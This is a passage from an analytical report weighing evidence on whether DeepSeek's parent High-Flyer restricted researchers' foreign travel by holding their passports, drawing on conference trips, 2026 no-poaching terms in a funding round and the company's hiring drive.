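Foreign travel by interns and university co-authors would reveal little about the rules for DeepSeek's permanent employees. In July 2025 *Native Sparse Attention*, a DeepSeek paper on processing long texts with less computation, won a best-paper award at ACL, a leading conference on language technology, in Vienna. The first author, Jingyang Yuan, was a Peking University student who had done the work as an intern at DeepSeek. A trip to Vienna by Yuan would be weak evidence because High-Flyer has much less power over a student than over a permanent employee. Trips by university co-authors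 would be weaker evidence still, since their own institutions may control their travel.

A conference programme does not prove that a listed speaker travelled, because the speaker may appear by video or send a co-author. A photograph from the award ceremony or an account from someone who met the speaker would be better evidence. Even then, the trip's significance would depend on the speaker's job and the date.

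| Who appears abroad | What it would show |
|---|---|
| An intern or university co-author | Very little about DeepSeek's employees |
| An employee who does not develop models | No total ban on travel |
| A leading model researcher, in 2025 | High-Flyer was not holding that person's passport, or returned it |
| A leading model researcher, after May 2026 | Officials approved the trip, or the person was not on their list |
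| A former DeepSeek researcher, soon after resigning | Any earlier restriction probably ended with the job |

Only the last case would clearly point to company policy, and only if there were good evidence that DeepSeek had previously restricted that person. In the other cases, neither the photograph nor the programme would show who had given permission.

A DeepSeek researcher's absence from a conference is even harder to interpret, because a late visa or an upcoming model release might explain it. Liang's dislike of publicity could also lead managers to refuse conference trips, but it would give them no reason to stop researchers from going on holiday.

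### Keeping staff from rivals

The strongest public evidence that DeepSeek's managers want to restrict where employees go comes from the company's 2026 fundraising. *DeepSeek急急急缺人！外国人也要* (李, 2026), citing The Information and other foreign media, reports that DeepSeek sought no-poaching terms in its first outside funding round, worth more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion). Liang told investors that they must not hire DeepSeek's employees or back them in starting their own companies, and the financing agreement included these terms.

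These terms support the explanation that holding passports was company policy, because they show Liang using his bargaining power to keep staff for commercial reasons. They also resemble the warning to headhunters that Noqta reported, except that here the demand clearly came from the company. But they are evidence of a motive in 2026, more than a year after High-Flyer reportedly collected the passports, and many founders worry about losing staff without taking their passports.

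Holding passports would also not stop a DeepSeek researcher from joining a competitor in China. Luo Fuli, who had worked on DeepSeek's V2 model, announced in November 2025 that she had joined Xiaomi, a phone and car maker based in Beijing. Competition for researchers is intense. Semafor reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was offering its AI team special stock options to keep its members from leaving, and that a Chinese robotics start-up had advertised an $18 million salary for a chief scientist.

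Holding passports makes commercial sense mainly as a way to stop researchers from joining foreign employers or founding a company somewhere like Singapore. If Liang's main worry in early 2025 was losing staff to ByteDance or Alibaba, money and contracts would have helped him far more. Officials worried about the same moves abroad, so a business motive does not rule out informal guidance, and a manager who already feared losing people to California would not have needed much persuading.

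DeepSeek's hiring drive gives its managers a reason to be careful about such restrictions. Cui wrote that he was interviewing every day, and 李 counted 47 open posts on the company's recruitment page on 22 June 2026. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek plans to at least double staff in all departments* (2026) reported that the company announced that plan three days later. In September, the head of the Harness team advertised about 150 openings, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly ramps up hiring as it maps out new growth plans* (2026).

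A company that needs so many people has a strong reason to keep its current staff, but also to avoid frightening applicants. Cui spent nine years at the American trading firm Jane Street, and recruits with a background like his would probably mind losing their passports more than most. The hiring drive therefore doesn't make either explanation more likely. It is also weak evidence about early 2025, when DeepSeek was much smaller and losing a few researchers would have hurt it more.

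If employees' passports are still being held, the expansion could make that harder to hide. DeepSeek said in its June notice that new recruits would work on the most important tasks from the start, so they would soon know the kind of secrets that holding passports was reportedly meant to protect. If High-Flyer still collects passports from people in such jobs, it will have to ask many of the recruits for theirs, and any of them could tell a reporter what reason the company gave.
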